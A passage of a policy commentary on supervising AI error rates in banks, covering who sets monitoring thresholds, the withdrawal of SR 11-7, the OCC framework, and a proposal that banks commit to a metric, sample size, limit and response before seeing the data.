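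The main argument against leaving thresholds open is that an organisation that wants to keep using a system can wait to see the result and then decide it is acceptable. OpenAI may have done this with its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor also can't easily tell which bank has the worse system when each bank picks its own metric.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models poorly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI, and the bank has to guess what answer will satisfy them. The OCC has since published its framework, which only partly addresses this complaint because it gives examiners topics to raise but no standard for judging the answers.

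The article also points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" despite its label as guidance. The finding doesn't establish the article's conclusion that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory force, because the law it concerned, which lets Congress review agencies' rules, also covers nonbinding statements.

Fixed limits are most defensible where existing law already imposes an absolute rule. A bank that may not make payments to sanctioned people, for example, cannot choose an acceptable rate of such payments. For error rates that depend on judgement, regulators could let the bank choose the limit but require it to write down the metric, sample size, limit and response before it sees the data. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires something close to this for testing, but Article 72 has no equivalent wording for monitoring.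 For the lending system, the bank might commit to checking 1,000 applications a month and, if more than 40 assessments are wrong, sending every new application to a loan officer until it has found the cause.
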